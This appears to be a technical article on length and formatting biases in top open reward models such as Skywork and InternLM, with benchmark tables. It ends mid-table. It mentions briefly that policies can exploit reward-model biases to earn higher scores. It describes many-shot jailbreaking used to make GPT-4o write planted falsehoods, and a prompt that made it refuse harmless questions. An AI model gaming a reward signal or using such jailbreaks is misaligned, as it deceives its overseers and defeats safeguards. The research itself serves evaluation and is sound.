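# Stylistic and length biases in top-ranked open reward models

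## Reward models and the open models that led the rankings

A reward model is a language model that takes a prompt and a response and returns a numerical score meant to track how good people would judge the response to be. Developers use these scores to improve other language models after their initial training on text. In the best-known use, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), an optimiser adjusts a second model, the policy, so that its responses earn higher scores. Developers also use the scores to filter training data or to pick the best of several drafts. In each case the score replaces a human reader, so the policy can pick up any feature that raises the score, even one irrelevant to quality.

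Some developers release their reward models for anyone to download. Models from two Chinese groups, Kunlun Tech's Skywork and Shanghai AI Laboratory's InternLM, have ranked at or near the top of public accuracy tables. Several research groups have since audited these models to test whether their scores depend on a response's substance or on its style, meaning features such as length, markdown formatting and tone that can change without affecting correctness.

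### How a reward model learns from preference pairs

Developers usually start from a finished chat model and replace the layer that predicts the next word with one that has a single output, which is random at first. They then train the model on preference pairs, each consisting of a prompt and two responses. One response is labelled chosen and the other rejected, but neither has a target score.

To turn wins into scores, developers rely on a statistical model for paired comparisons that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. As Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues (2024), in *RewardBench*, set it out, the probability that the chosen response beats the rejected one depends on the two scores r:

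P = e^r(chosen) / (e^r(chosen) + e^r(rejected)) = σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected))

Here σ is the sigmoid function, σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^−z), which squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Training minimises the Bradley-Terry loss, which is minus the logarithm of that probability:

loss = −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected))

The model card for InternLM's 20-billion-parameter reward model includes an example pair that can be used to work through the loss. A user says hello and asks for the assistant's name. One response gives a name and offers help, and the model scores it 0.768. The other response is "I have no idea", which the model scores −2.223. The difference is 2.99, and its sigmoid, 0.952, is the probability the model gives to the first response being preferred. If that response is labelled as chosen, the loss is about 0.05. If the scores were equal, the probability would be one half and the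 loss 0.69. If an annotator had labelled the unhelpful response as chosen, the loss would be 3.04. The gradient on the score difference would also be about twenty times as large as with the correct label, because it is proportional to 1 minus the probability the model gives to the labelled winner.

The formula depends only on the difference between the two scores, so adding 10 to both changes nothing. A score of 0.768 therefore has no meaning without the score of another response to the same prompt.

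The formula also doesn't include the reason for the label. A very simple reward model might score a response by multiplying its word count by one weight, w, that starts at 0. The first training step moves w in the direction of the average word-count difference between chosen and rejected responses, so if the chosen ones are longer on average, w becomes positive and the loss falls. A large network can use far better features than word count, but where length and correctness both predict the label, the loss gives no signal about which one the network should use.

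### What pairwise accuracy measures

The standard test of a reward model is pairwise accuracy, the share of preference pairs in which the chosen response gets the higher score. Random guessing gives 50 per cent. Accuracy depends only on which response scores higher, not on the margin or the reason, so a win by 0.01 counts as much as a win by 5. If the chosen response is longer in 80 of a test set's 100 pairs, a program that scores responses by word count gets 80 per cent.

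OpenAssistant, an open-source project, released a reward model based on DeBERTa, a small text-classification network. *One Bias After Another* (2026) tested it on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, after having a language model rewrite concise solutions at two to three times the length with the same answer. The reward model scored a correct solution above an incorrect one 83.7 per cent of the time when the correct solution was verbose, but only 49.5 per cent of the time, about chance, when it was concise. A test with only verbose correct solutions would have made the model look like a decent grader of arithmetic.

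OpenAssistant's developers had encountered a version of the problem. The model card for their *Reward model trained from human feedback* reports that DeBERTa scored 99.88 per cent on one synthetic dataset but 61.57 per cent on comparisons from WebGPT, an OpenAI question-answering project. The developers thought the near-perfect score was probably due to a surface pattern that separates chosen from rejected responses, but they did not identify the pattern.

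### RewardBench as a ranking

RewardBench, from the Allen Institute for AI, was the first public benchmark built to compare reward models, and for a time its ranking was the one developers cited. Lambert and colleagues built it because accuracy on older preference datasets topped out at 60 to 70 per cent, since annotators disagreed. RewardBench instead uses pairs in which one response is verifiably better, for example because the other contains a bug or a wrong fact. Its 2,985 pairs fall into four sections: Chat (358), Chat Hard (456), Safety (740) and Reasoning (1,431, mostly working code against buggy code).

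Many pairs in the Chat section compare an answer from a strong model, such as GPT-4 Turbo, with one from a weak model, such as Alpaca 7B. The strong model's answers tend to be more polished as well as more correct, and most leading reward models score above 90 per cent on this section. Chat Hard includes rejected responses that look good but answer a slightly different question, and some otherwise good reward models score below 50 per cent on it.

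Published totals are calculated in two ways. The original paper's totals include a fifth section, made up of older test sets, at half weight, while later tables average only the other four sections. ArmoRM, the 8-billion-parameter model that led the first table, scores 89.0 under the first method and 90.8 under the second.

The RewardBench ranking also became crowded at the top. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) compared 31 open models and found that a rise from about 80 to above 90 on RewardBench brought no consistent gain on newer benchmarks. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) found that, among top models, higher RewardBench scores correlated with worse results when training a policy. The Allen Institute responded with a harder test, *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025). In most sections, a reward model has to pick one correct response out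 of four, which lowers the guessing rate to 25 per cent. Models score about 20 points lower on average than on the first version.

### InternLM2's conditional reward model

InternLM offers reward models with 1.8, 7 and 20 billion parameters, and uploaded the weights of the largest on 28 June 2024 (InternLM, 2024). The largest is based on InternLM2-Chat-20B-SFT, a chat model that had not yet gone through reinforcement learning. InternLM trained the reward model on over 2.4 million preference pairs in English and Chinese, some labelled by people and some synthesised by AI.

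InternLM's reward model handles conflicting preferences in an unusual way. A refusal, for example, can be the right response to a dangerous request but useless for a harmless question. Meta's Llama 2 team dealt with this by training separate reward models. InternLM trained a single model and steered it with system prompts, which are instructions placed before the conversation. Each kind of data has its own system prompt during training, and the developer adds the prompt that fits the domain when scoring a response. The same response can therefore get a different score under a different prompt.

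InternLM also changed the loss. Its focal ranking loss multiplies the Bradley-Terry term by a factor that shrinks as the model becomes more certain of the right answer:

loss = −(1 − 2·max(0, P − ½))² · log P

For the pair about the assistant's name, where P is 0.952, the factor is about 0.009, which cuts the loss from 0.05 to under 0.0005. A pair that the model ranks in the wrong order keeps its full loss. Easy pairs therefore have almost no effect on training, although they would otherwise dominate because there are so many of them. A second term, with a small weight, keeps the scores between −5 and 5.

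The 20B model scored 89.5 on RewardBench, with 98.6 on Chat and 74.1 on Chat Hard. To keep the comparison fair, InternLM left out the system prompts that steer the model in that evaluation.

### The first Skywork-Reward models

*Skywork-Reward* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2024) introduced Skywork's first generation of reward models. The team gathered about 378,000 public preference pairs, cut them to 81,973, and used those to train Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B, from Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, and Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B, from Google's Gemma-2-27B-it. Both used the plain Bradley-Terry loss. The team had tried seven alternatives on the Gemma model, but none beat the plain loss's average of 93.8 on RewardBench. InternLM's focal loss with its penalty, one of the seven, reached 93.4.

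In October 2024 the 27B model ranked first on the RewardBench leaderboard and the 8B model seventh. The same two base models had scored only 88.1 and 86.9 when trained on a popular mixture of 700,000 pairs, so the selection of pairs accounted for much of the improvement. The selected pairs came from four sources.

| Source | Pairs | Who wrote the responses | Who or what picked the winner |
|---|---|---|---|
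| HelpSteer2 | 7,221 | People and six language models | People |
| WildGuardMix | 6,709 | Eight language models | People |
| OffsetBias | 8,504 | GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus | GPT-4 |
| Magpie (four sets) | 59,539 | Llama 3 and Llama 3.1 models | ArmoRM |

People labelled 17 per cent of the pairs and GPT-4 another 10 per cent. ArmoRM, a reward model that had earlier led RewardBench, labelled the remaining 73 per cent. In the Magpie data, Llama models wrote both the prompts and the responses. ArmoRM scored five responses to each prompt, and the highest-scoring became the chosen response and the lowest-scoring the rejected one. Liu and colleagues then ranked the pairs by ArmoRM's average score and kept the top 30 per cent in both mathematics and coding and 10 per cent of everything else.

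If ArmoRM gives extra credit for length or formatting, those labels carry the same bias. Skywork's team noticed that responses from the small Llama 3 8B often scored higher than those from the 70B models. They suspected a rating bias and subtracted 0.1 from the scores of the 8B set and 0.05 from those of the Llama 3 70B set. This shifted the choice of pairs towards larger models, but it could not change which response won within a pair, because both responses came from the same model and had the same amount subtracted.

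Skywork also filtered the human-labelled part of its data by machine. It derived pairs from WildGuardMix, a safety dataset, by choosing refusals for harmful prompts and compliance for benign ones. For the adversarial prompts, the team kept only the pairs that an earlier version of its reward model already scored correctly, since the full set had hurt general performance more than it helped safety.

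OffsetBias, by contrast, is designed to counter the tendency to mistake form for quality. Its rejected responses look well made but contain specific errors. This may help explain why the 27B model scored 91.4 on Chat Hard, while ArmoRM, which labelled most of the 27B model's training data, scored 76.8. So the 27B model did not simply copy ArmoRM's judgments, at least on the kind of trap found in Chat Hard.

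The RewardBench team warned Skywork that about 5,000 prompts in one Magpie set might overlap with the benchmark's prompts. Skywork removed them, retrained both models on 77,000 pairs and released the results as v0.2. The scores rose slightly, to 94.3 for the 27B model and 93.1 for the 8B model, whereas they would be expected to fall if the overlap had inflated them.

The collection's influence spread well beyond Skywork. Liu and colleagues found in 2025 that 16 of the top 20 models on RewardBench built directly or indirectly on the same base model or used highly similar training data. High rankings are therefore weaker evidence of independent success than they seem, and a bias in the shared base model or data could appear in many models at once.

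### Skywork-Reward-V2

For the second generation, released in July 2025, Skywork selected training data from a very large pool instead of carefully selecting it from a small one. It drew 40 million preference pairs from more than 40 public sources and trained on a curated subset of 26 million. People verified a small part, while language models and reward models labelled or filtered the rest. The cleaned 80,000-pair collection from 2024 served as the seed. The loss is again plain Bradley-Terry.

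Four of the eight models use Alibaba's Qwen3 as their base, at 0.6, 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters, and three use Meta's Llama 3 series, at 1, 3 and 8 billion. The eighth, Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B-40M, is an experimental release also trained on pairs that the curation had discarded, with their chosen and rejected labels swapped.

Scores vary with the base model. On RewardBench 2, the 8B model built on Llama 3.1 scored 84.1 and the one built on Qwen3 scored 78.2, although both had the same training data and nominal size. An audit result for "Skywork-Reward-V2" therefore means little unless the reader knows which of the eight models the auditors ran. Liu and colleagues report that the Llama-based 8B model beat every earlier open reward model on all seven benchmarks they used, including RM-Bench, which tests whether models favor substance over style. Malik and colleagues, who are independent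 of Skywork, also rank it first on RewardBench 2, ahead of Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro acting as a judge.

### Open models used for comparison

Audits usually run some open models from outside China alongside these. The American chipmaker NVIDIA trained Nemotron-340B-Reward on HelpSteer2, whose human ratings grade each response on five attributes, including correctness and verbosity. It was the strongest model on RewardBench before Skywork's. The Allen Institute's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct-RM-RB2 and its 70B version came out of the RewardBench 2 experiments, in which Malik and colleagues trained Bradley-Terry models on the institute's Tulu preference data, Skywork's 2024 collection, or both. OpenAssistant's DeBERTa, by far the weakest of the three, was trained on four public comparison sets that cover web-assisted answers, summaries, synthetic instructions, and Anthropic's dialogues on helpfulness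 and harmlessness.

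## RM-Bench and the test of substance against style

RewardBench often pairs a strong model's answer with a weak model's, so a reward model can pick the winner by polish alone. *RM-Bench* (Yantao Liu et al., 2024) removes that shortcut. In most of its pairs, the same strong model wrote both responses, the worse response contains an error, and each response comes in three styles. Testers can then see whether a reward model's scores depend on the error or the style.

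RM-Bench opens with an example about Schrödinger's cat, the thought experiment in which a cat in a sealed box counts as both alive and dead until someone looks. The correct one-sentence answer is that the cat illustrates quantum superposition. URM-LLaMa-3-8B, an open reward model, gave this answer a score of 4.48. Replacing "superposition" with "entanglement", which concerns linked particles, made the answer false but lowered the score by only 0.01, to 4.47. Adding a seven-word closing remark to the false answer about how paradoxical quantum mechanics is raised the score by 0.19, to 4.66.

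### Pairs that differ by an error

GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, wrote nearly all the responses. For the chat domain, Liu and colleagues started with AlpacaEval, a set of open-ended questions, and removed 286 prompts unrelated to facts about the world. They used GPT-4o's answers to the remaining 519 as the chosen responses.

The rejected response is the chosen response with a factual error inserted. Chat models tend not to write falsehoods when asked, so the team used many-shot jailbreaking, which fills the prompt with examples so that the model continues a pattern it would otherwise refuse. Most of the prompt's 23 examples show a true sentence, a description of an error, and the corrupted sentence with the wrong words marked. One error adds a third cruciate ligament to the human knee, and another adds the operating systems CentOS and Ubuntu to a list of web browsers. Human annotators then checked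 that the chosen response was factually correct and that the rejected one contained the error. They dropped any prompt that failed either check, which left 183 of the original 519.

RM-Bench needed no jailbreak to get incorrect code and math answers from GPT-4o, which already makes mistakes in both domains. The team had GPT-4o answer programming problems from HumanEvalPack and competition problems from the MATH dataset several times each, with increased randomness. They checked the code with unit tests and the math against reference answers. They kept one correct and one incorrect solution per problem, and dropped any problem that GPT-4o always solved or never solved.

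These errors can be very small. One problem is to write a function that rounds a number to the nearest integer and rounds halves away from zero, so that 14.5 becomes 15. The rejected solution is correct except that it uses Python's built-in rounding function, which turns 14.5 into 14. Its longer versions also include the false statement that the built-in function handles halves as required.

The safety domain has two groups of prompts. The first has 157 harmless questions that sound alarming, such as how to kill an enemy in a video game. The chosen response helps and the rejected one refuses. The team produced the refusals by giving GPT-4o a system prompt that made it over-cautious. The second group has 284 harmful requests, for which GPT-4o's refusal is the chosen response. GPT-4o would not write the harmful answers, so the rejected responses come from an "uncensored" version of Llama 3.1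 8B. The chosen and rejected responses in this group therefore come from models of very different strength, which is the weakness of RewardBench that RM-Bench set out to avoid.

### Three styles and nine comparisons

GPT-4o usually gives long answers formatted in markdown, the symbols that produce headings, bold type and bullet points. Liu and colleagues used its original responses as the markdown version. They then had GPT-4o remove the markdown without changing the content to make a detailed plain-text version, and summarise that to make a concise version. Each prompt has six texts, three correct and three wrong. Their average lengths in tokens, the word fragments that language models read, differ a great deal between domains.

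| Domain | Correct: concise | Correct: detailed | Correct: markdown | Wrong: concise | Wrong: detailed | Wrong: markdown |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 40 | 351 | 423 | 40 | 406 | 489 |
| Safety | 25 | 172 | 385 | 29 | 183 | 438 |
| Math | 319 | 500 | 720 | 321 | 504 | 720 |
| Code | 503 | 628 | 664 | 488 | 623 | 658 |

In chat, a correct answer of about 40 tokens can be paired with a wrong one of about 489, some twelve times as long. In code, the longest wrong answers are only about 1.3 times as long as the concise correct ones, since a program can't be shortened much.

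A tester compares every correct text with every wrong text, which gives a three-by-three matrix of nine comparisons per prompt. Suppose the "reward model" is a program that counts words. In the benchmark's Schrödinger's cat item, the three correct answers have 19, 51 and 112 words, and the three wrong ones have 19, 42 and about 75.

| | Wrong, concise (19) | Wrong, detailed (42) | Wrong, markdown (about 75) |
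|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, concise (19) | tie | loses | loses |
| Correct, detailed (51) | wins | wins | loses |
| Correct, markdown (112) | wins | wins | wins |

Below the diagonal, the correct answer has the more elaborate style. Easy accuracy is the average of those three cells, and the word counter scores 100 per cent. Along the diagonal the styles match, and Normal accuracy is the average of those cells. The word counter gets two out of three, because a tie counts as a miss. Above the diagonal the wrong answer has the more elaborate style. Hard accuracy is the average of those cells, and the word counter scores zero. Over a whole domain, each cell holds the percentage of prompts on which the correct answer won, and the overall figures average the four domains with equal weight.

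A program that knows nothing about physics therefore gets five of the nine comparisons right. Its result on the diagonal shows that answers matched in style can still differ in length. In this item, the correct answers are longer than the wrong ones in the same style. Across the chat domain, the wrong answers run longer, by 55 tokens in plain text and 66 with markdown, so a reward model that favours length is at a slight disadvantage there even on Normal pairs.

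### Scores of the open models in 2024

Liu and colleagues tested nearly 40 reward models on RM-Bench. The results below date from 2024, before Skywork released its second-generation models, which scored higher.

| Model | Easy | Normal | Hard | Easy minus Hard | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | 89.0 | 74.7 | 46.6 | 42.4 | 70.1 |
| Nemotron-340B-Reward | 81.0 | 71.4 | 56.1 | 24.9 | 69.5 |
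| internlm2-20b-reward | 82.6 | 71.6 | 50.7 | 31.9 | 68.3 |
| internlm2-7b-reward | 85.4 | 70.7 | 45.1 | 40.3 | 67.1 |

Skywork's 8B model had the highest average but fell below chance on Hard pairs. When the wrong answer had the more elaborate style, the model scored it higher more than half the time. InternLM's 7B model did slightly worse, and its 20B model was about at chance.

The safety domain inflates Skywork's overall figure. The model's Hard accuracy was 93.4 in safety but 33.9 in chat, 28.4 in math and 30.7 in code, an average of 31 across the last three. Formatting does not hide the difference between a refusal and instructions for robbing a bank, but a wrongly rounded half is easy to miss.

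InternLM's 20B model has a very different profile.

| Domain | Skywork 8B: Easy / Normal / Hard | InternLM 20B: Easy / Normal / Hard |
|---|---|---|
| Chat | 94.7 / 80.0 / 33.9 | 92.3 / 73.4 / 23.7 |
| Math | 87.6 / 65.9 / 28.4 | 64.9 / 68.2 / 67.4 |
| Code | 75.9 / 56.9 / 30.7 | 76.3 / 56.6 / 37.1 |
| Safety | 97.7 / 96.1 / 93.4 | 96.8 / 88.4 / 74.5 |

In math its three scores are nearly equal, so style had almost no effect on its choices. In chat the gap between its scores was larger than Skywork's. InternLM's 7B model shows the same pattern, with a Hard score of 67.0 in math and 20.0 in chat. A single figure for "style bias" would therefore misrepresent these models. I would also be wary of crediting the math result to InternLM's system prompts or focal loss, because the benchmark can't show which part of the training produced it.

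Nemotron-340B-Reward had the smallest gap of the four. It rates correctness and verbosity separately, which should keep one from influencing the other. To test this, Liu and colleagues plotted both ratings for every concise and detailed response. The correctness rating clearly separated correct from wrong responses only in the safety domain. In math and code the two groups largely overlapped, so the rating was a weak indicator of correctness there.

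The paper gives the number of chat prompts as 183 in its text and 129 in its data table. The 2024 results use the set of 183. Skywork's Hard accuracy in chat is 33.88 per cent, which matches 186 wins out of 549, and 183 prompts with three Hard comparisons each make 549 comparisons. With 129 prompts there would be 387 comparisons, and no whole number of wins gives 33.88. Later papers appear to use the smaller set. *RightDiff* (2026) lists 129 chat prompts, and *AdaJudge* (2026) puts the whole benchmark at about 1,330 prompts, which fits 129 but not 183. Chat scores from 2024 and from later papers probably cover different sets of prompts, so small differences between them mean little.

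### What the gap between Easy and Hard measures

A simplified reward model makes the gap easier to interpret. Let its score be the sum of a part c for content and a part for style, where k is 0 for a concise response, 1 for a detailed one and 2 for one with markdown, and s is the value of one step up in style:

score = c + s·k

The correct response wins when

(c_correct − c_wrong) + s·(k_correct − k_wrong) > 0

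On Normal pairs the style term is zero, so only content affects the result. The difference in k is 1 or 2 on Easy pairs and −1 or −2 on Hard pairs. If s is positive, style increases the correct answer's lead on Easy pairs and reduces it on Hard pairs, so accuracy is higher on Easy pairs. If s is negative, accuracy is higher on Hard pairs. The sign of the gap between Easy and Hard accuracy therefore gives the direction of the bias.

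The size of the gap is harder to interpret, because it depends on the style bonus s relative to the difference in content. A reward model with a large style bonus still shows almost no gap if the content difference is larger, as with Skywork's scores on harmful requests, where all three accuracies lie between 97 and 99. A small gap can also come from a model that does little better than guessing, such as SteerLM-70B, another model in the 2024 table, which scored 48.3, 54.9 and 54.3. Normal accuracy distinguishes these two cases, so a reader needs it along with the gap.

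Average accuracy almost completely hides the bias. A model that favors style can lose points on Hard pairs and regain them on Easy pairs, and a model that judged only style would average 50%. Skywork scored 0.6 points higher than Nemotron on average accuracy but 9.5 points lower on Hard pairs.

Hard accuracy alone can also mislead. SOLAR-10.7B-Instruct, a chat model from the South Korean company Upstage, scored 57.5 on Easy, 67.6 on Normal and 69.4 on Hard. Its Hard score was 23 points higher than Skywork's. But SOLAR was less accurate when the correct answer was the more elaborate one, which is a bias in the other direction. On harmful requests, it picked the correct refusal 95.7 per cent of the time when the refusal had the plainer style and 46.7 per cent of the time when it had the richer one. The three models with the highest Hard accuracy in the full table all scored lower on Easy than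 on Hard.

SOLAR's scores may partly reflect how the test turns a chat model into a reward model. Upstage trained SOLAR with Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), which adjusts a chat model on preference pairs directly and needs no separate scorer. Liu and colleagues derive a score for such models from probabilities:

score = log( π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) )

Here π(y|x) is the probability the trained model assigns to response y given prompt x, and π_ref(y|x) is the probability under a reference model, usually the model before DPO. Where no reference model was available, RM-Bench set π_ref to 1. The score is then the logarithm of the response's probability, which falls with nearly every added token, so longer responses tend to score lower regardless of their content.

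This arithmetic can't fully explain reversed gaps. A Tulu model that the Allen Institute trained with DPO on Anthropic's dialogues scored 53.6 on Easy and 69.6 on Hard, even though its score used a reference model. An ordinary reward model trained on the same dialogues had the usual bias, scoring 69.2 on Easy and 49.7 on Hard. The training method can evidently change the direction of the bias even when the preference data stay the same.

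Wang, Donoway and Murfet (2026), in *Patterning in Practice*, show how Hard accuracy can rise. They trained a reward model from Google's Gemma 2 9B on Skywork's cleaned 2024 data, and it scored 87.6 on Easy, 70.6 on Normal and 42.4 on Hard, close to Skywork's own 8B model. They then reweighted the training pairs to lower the loss on Hard pairs and raise it on Easy ones, and retrained. Hard accuracy rose by 14.2 points, while Easy fell by 14.0 and Normal by 1.5. The model had become less responsive to style, but no better at telling right from wrong between responses of the same style.

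That is an improvement in most domains, but not all. On harmless questions that sound alarming, Easy accuracy fell from 96.3 to 52.2 while Hard rose from 74.9 to 89.1, so the bias reversed. The correct response to these questions is a full answer and the wrong one is a refusal, so a length penalty works against the correct response. When Wang and colleagues reweighted the pairs by length alone, Hard accuracy exceeded Easy accuracy across the whole benchmark.

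### Weak points of the test

The concise versions are summaries, and a summary may leave out what made the answer good. *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (2026), which looks for mislabelled test items, identifies RM-Bench's style variants as a frequent source of them. When a summary is compared with a detailed answer that has one flaw, the missing detail can be a worse fault than the flaw. A careful reader might then prefer the response labelled rejected, and the benchmark would count a sensible score as an error.

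This objection is strongest in chat, where the summaries average 40 tokens and the planted error may concern a side detail. It is much weaker in math, where the concise solutions still average 319 tokens and a wrong final answer is wrong at any length. InternLM's 20B model scored 67.4 on Hard math pairs and 68.2 on Normal ones, so the concise solutions kept enough for a reward model to recognise them as correct. Skywork's 28.4 on the same Hard pairs is therefore hard to attribute to the summaries. The low Hard scores in chat probably overstate the bias, but measuring by how much would require people to judge the concise and detailed versions side by side.

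RM-Bench used annotators, unit tests and reference answers to check the original responses, but the paper describes no second check after GPT-4o rewrote them. A summary could drop the sentence containing the planted error, leaving two correct answers and a meaningless label. Summarizing could also break a correct program.

The rewriting also changed the responses' length and content. GPT-4o had instructions to remove the markdown and leave the content alone, but the average chosen response in the safety domain shrank from 385 tokens to 172, far more than removing markdown symbols can explain. In the Schrödinger's cat item, the correct markdown answer describes the radioactive atom, the Geiger counter and the poison, while the plain version omits all three. The markdown versions are therefore also longer and more detailed than the plain ones, and since no version is both concise and formatted,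 RM-Bench can't separate the effect of markdown from the effect of length.

Wang and colleagues found that the weights their method assigned to training pairs were related to differences in both length and formatting between the two responses. Among the 17,029 pairs whose responses differed by fewer than 30 words, the relation with formatting almost disappeared. Judging by RM-Bench's losses, the method had mostly corrected a length bias.

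GPT-4o wrote almost all of RM-Bench, which raises another concern. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that a reward model built on GPT-4o might favour its style, but note that they tested no such model. This is only partly reassuring, since a model can also pick up that style from its training data, and Skywork's collection includes responses by GPT-4. Still, a preference for GPT-4o's style would not bias most of the comparisons, because GPT-4o wrote both responses. Relying on one model does limit the range of styles. RM-Bench's "detailed" and "markdown" responses reflect how GPT-4o added detail and used markdown in 2024, and a reward model could react differently to another model's formatting. Liu and colleagues planned to add responses from Gemini, Llama and Claude models.

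RM-Bench varies only two features of style, length and markdown, so a reward model could have equal Easy, Normal and Hard scores and still respond to other features. The paper reports that one reward model from the Tulu series strongly favoured responses that were bare code with no explanation, and suggests that others may reward stock phrases such as "think step by step".

RM-Bench's prompts come from public test sets that developers also use to evaluate finished chat models. This reuse weakens any claim that a good RM-Bench score predicts a good policy, because the reward model and the policy may be tested on the same questions. Malik and colleagues collected new prompts from people for RewardBench 2 partly to avoid this problem. Liu and colleagues did find a moderate correlation between RM-Bench scores and the performance of trained policies, on a small set of models with a common base.

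Hard pairs are also more extreme than most of the pairs a reward model scores in use. Drafts that a developer samples from one policy rarely differ twelvefold in length. The 34 per cent Hard accuracy of Skywork's model in chat shows that a style difference of that size can outweigh the kind of factual error RM-Bench uses, not that the model would choose the worse of two ordinary drafts two times out of three.

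## Skywork-Reward-V2's rise on RM-Bench and what it shows

Skywork's second generation of reward models scored far higher on RM-Bench than the models of 2024. Liu and colleagues at Skywork, who did not build RM-Bench, report an average of 92.8 for the version based on Llama 3.1 8B and 96.0 for its experimental 40M variant. The versions based on Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.2-1B averaged 82.6 and 76.4, respectively. The team also breaks the scores down by style and includes some older models for comparison.

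| Model | Easy | Normal | Hard | Easy minus Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B-v0.2 (2024) | 88.9 | 71.9 | 42.1 | 46.8 |
| internlm2-20b-reward (2024) | 79.4 | 74.2 | 62.8 | 16.6 |
| V2, Qwen3-0.6B | 90.3 | 78.0 | 54.8 | 35.5 |
| V2, Llama-3.2-1B | 91.3 | 79.9 | 57.8 | 33.5 |
| V2, Llama-3.2-3B | 91.5 | 84.1 | 67.8 | 23.7 |
| V2, Qwen3-8B | 91.9 | 85.7 | 70.1 | 21.8 |
| V2, Llama-3.1-8B | 97.0 | 95.0 | 86.5 | 10.5 |
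| V2, Llama-3.1-8B-40M | 97.6 | 96.9 | 93.5 | 4.1 |

Liu and colleagues write that the V2 models beat every older model in all three columns and have much smaller gaps. Their figures support this only for the two V2 models based on Llama 3.1 8B. InternLM's older 20B model has a smaller gap than the remaining six V2 models and higher Hard accuracy than the three smallest.

The figures for the older models are also inconsistent. RM-Bench's developers measured 50.7 for InternLM's 20B model on Hard pairs, 12 points below Skywork's figure. Skywork's earlier 8B model, v0.2, averages 72.1 in one of the paper's tables and 64.7 in another. The Llama-based V2 model therefore gained 21 or 28 points over v0.2, a large rise either way.

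### The two stages of curation

Liu and colleagues began with public preference pairs whose labels they had not yet checked. Several language models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, wrote a description of each pair, covering the type of task, how objective and controversial the choice was, the qualities a good response should have, and a guideline for judging the pair.

In the first stage, people checked a small part of the pool, starting with Skywork's 2024 collection. The work took about nine months and involved fewer than 20 annotators, some of whom also wrote the paper. They could use search engines and language models to check facts, math and code, but could not leave the decision entirely to a language model. They prioritized objective, uncontroversial pairs and discarded pairs where they couldn't tell which response was better. At the reported pace of 2,000 to 3,000 pairs a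 week, nine months would give roughly 80,000 to 120,000 pairs, less than half a per cent of the final 26 million.

The human-checked pairs became the "gold" set, for testing, and pairs labelled by language models became the "silver" set, for training. Skywork then repeated three steps:

1. Train a reward model on the silver set and test it on the gold set. For each gold pair, record P, the probability that the model gives to the response people chose.
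2. Search the pool for similar pairs. If P is 0.5 or lower, take eight. Otherwise take 8 × (1 − P), rounded up, so a P of 0.6 brings in four pairs and a P of 0.95 only one.
3. Have language models label the new pairs. Each prompt includes up to eight similar pairs with human labels. Each model judges the pair several times, and the verdicts of all the models are then combined.

This loop concentrates new labels where the reward model makes mistakes. Skywork labelled fewer than a million pairs this way.

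The second stage needed no human annotators. Skywork trained a separate "gold" reward model on the human-checked pairs alone. Language models relabelled pairs whose original label differed from the prediction of the best reward model from the loop. Skywork also kept pairs whose original label matched the gold reward model's prediction and that of either the language models or the best reward model. About 5 million pairs passed this test without relabelling. For the 40M variant, Skywork swapped and added 14 million discarded pairs.

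None of these steps measures or balances length, markdown or tone. Two of Skywork's choices could still have weakened the link between style and the label. Annotators who look up a fact rely less on how confident or complete an answer looks, and about 75 per cent of the pairs have an objective answer. Liu and colleagues also found in early experiments that reward models trained on pairs with opposite preferences tended to learn surface cues such as text format. Writing down the criterion for each pair helped, but they left this finding out of the main text because they had not studied it enough.

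Liu and colleagues first posted the paper on 2 July 2025. A later version lists GPT-OSS-120B, which OpenAI released that August, among the models that labelled data. That version may therefore describe some work done after Skywork released the reward models.

### Data volume against curation

Liu and colleagues used an early collection of 16 million pairs to separate the effect of more data from that of better data. The scores below are averages over several benchmarks, including RM-Bench.

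| Training data | Start | After eight rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Original labels | 70.0 | 72.2 |
| Filtered by models, no human guidance | 71.0 | 74.2 |
| Filtered with human guidance | 71.0 | 79.0 |
| Filtered with human guidance, discarded pairs swapped | 73.0 | 83.0 |

Adding another 12 million uncurated pairs did not improve on the starting model. Curated data kept helping as more was added, although 290,000 curated pairs were enough to pass the average score of the best earlier open model, which has 70 billion parameters.

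Skywork also trained a separate reward model on each of 39 public preference datasets. Their average scores on RM-Bench ranged from 51.6 to 73.5, and a model trained on all the datasets together scored 70.2. The models trained on two collections of votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare anonymous chatbots, averaged only 55.6 and 58.4. Such low scores would be expected if voters often reward style, though an average can't show the direction of a bias.

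The type of human labelling also mattered. Labels from people who saw only the conversation and the two responses raised the average score of 71.0 by 0.4 points. The gain rose to 1.1 points when annotators also had the descriptions written by language models, and to 3.2 under the full protocol, which added search and other tools. This may be because annotators who can't check an answer have little to judge except how it looks. But these are again averages over several benchmarks, so they don't show how much of the gain came from resistance to style.

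### Better judgment, a length penalty or familiar pairs

A length penalty would raise Hard accuracy and lower Easy accuracy, as the reweighting by Wang, Donoway and Murfet did. The Llama-based V2 model instead scored higher than Skywork's 27B model of 2024 in all three conditions. This counts against a length penalty as the main cause of the rise, but doesn't rule out a penalty, because one changes accuracy only when it is large enough to change which response scores higher. Audits with other tests have found that V2 penalises length.

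A rough calculation, which extends the simplified model used earlier for RM-Bench, can separate content from style. Suppose the correct answer's lead in content varies across pairs along a bell curve, and measure it in standard deviations of that curve. If m is the average lead and d is the average push from style, then

Easy = Φ(m + d), Normal = Φ(m), Hard = Φ(m − d)

Here Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below x. After the accuracies are converted back to standard deviations, m is the Normal value and d is half the difference between the Easy and Hard values.

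| Model | Lead in content, m | Push from style, d |
|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B-v0.2 (2024) | 0.58 | 0.71 |
| V2, Qwen3-8B | 1.07 | 0.44 |
| V2, Llama-3.1-8B | 1.64 | 0.39 |
| V2, Llama-3.1-8B-40M | 1.87 | 0.23 |

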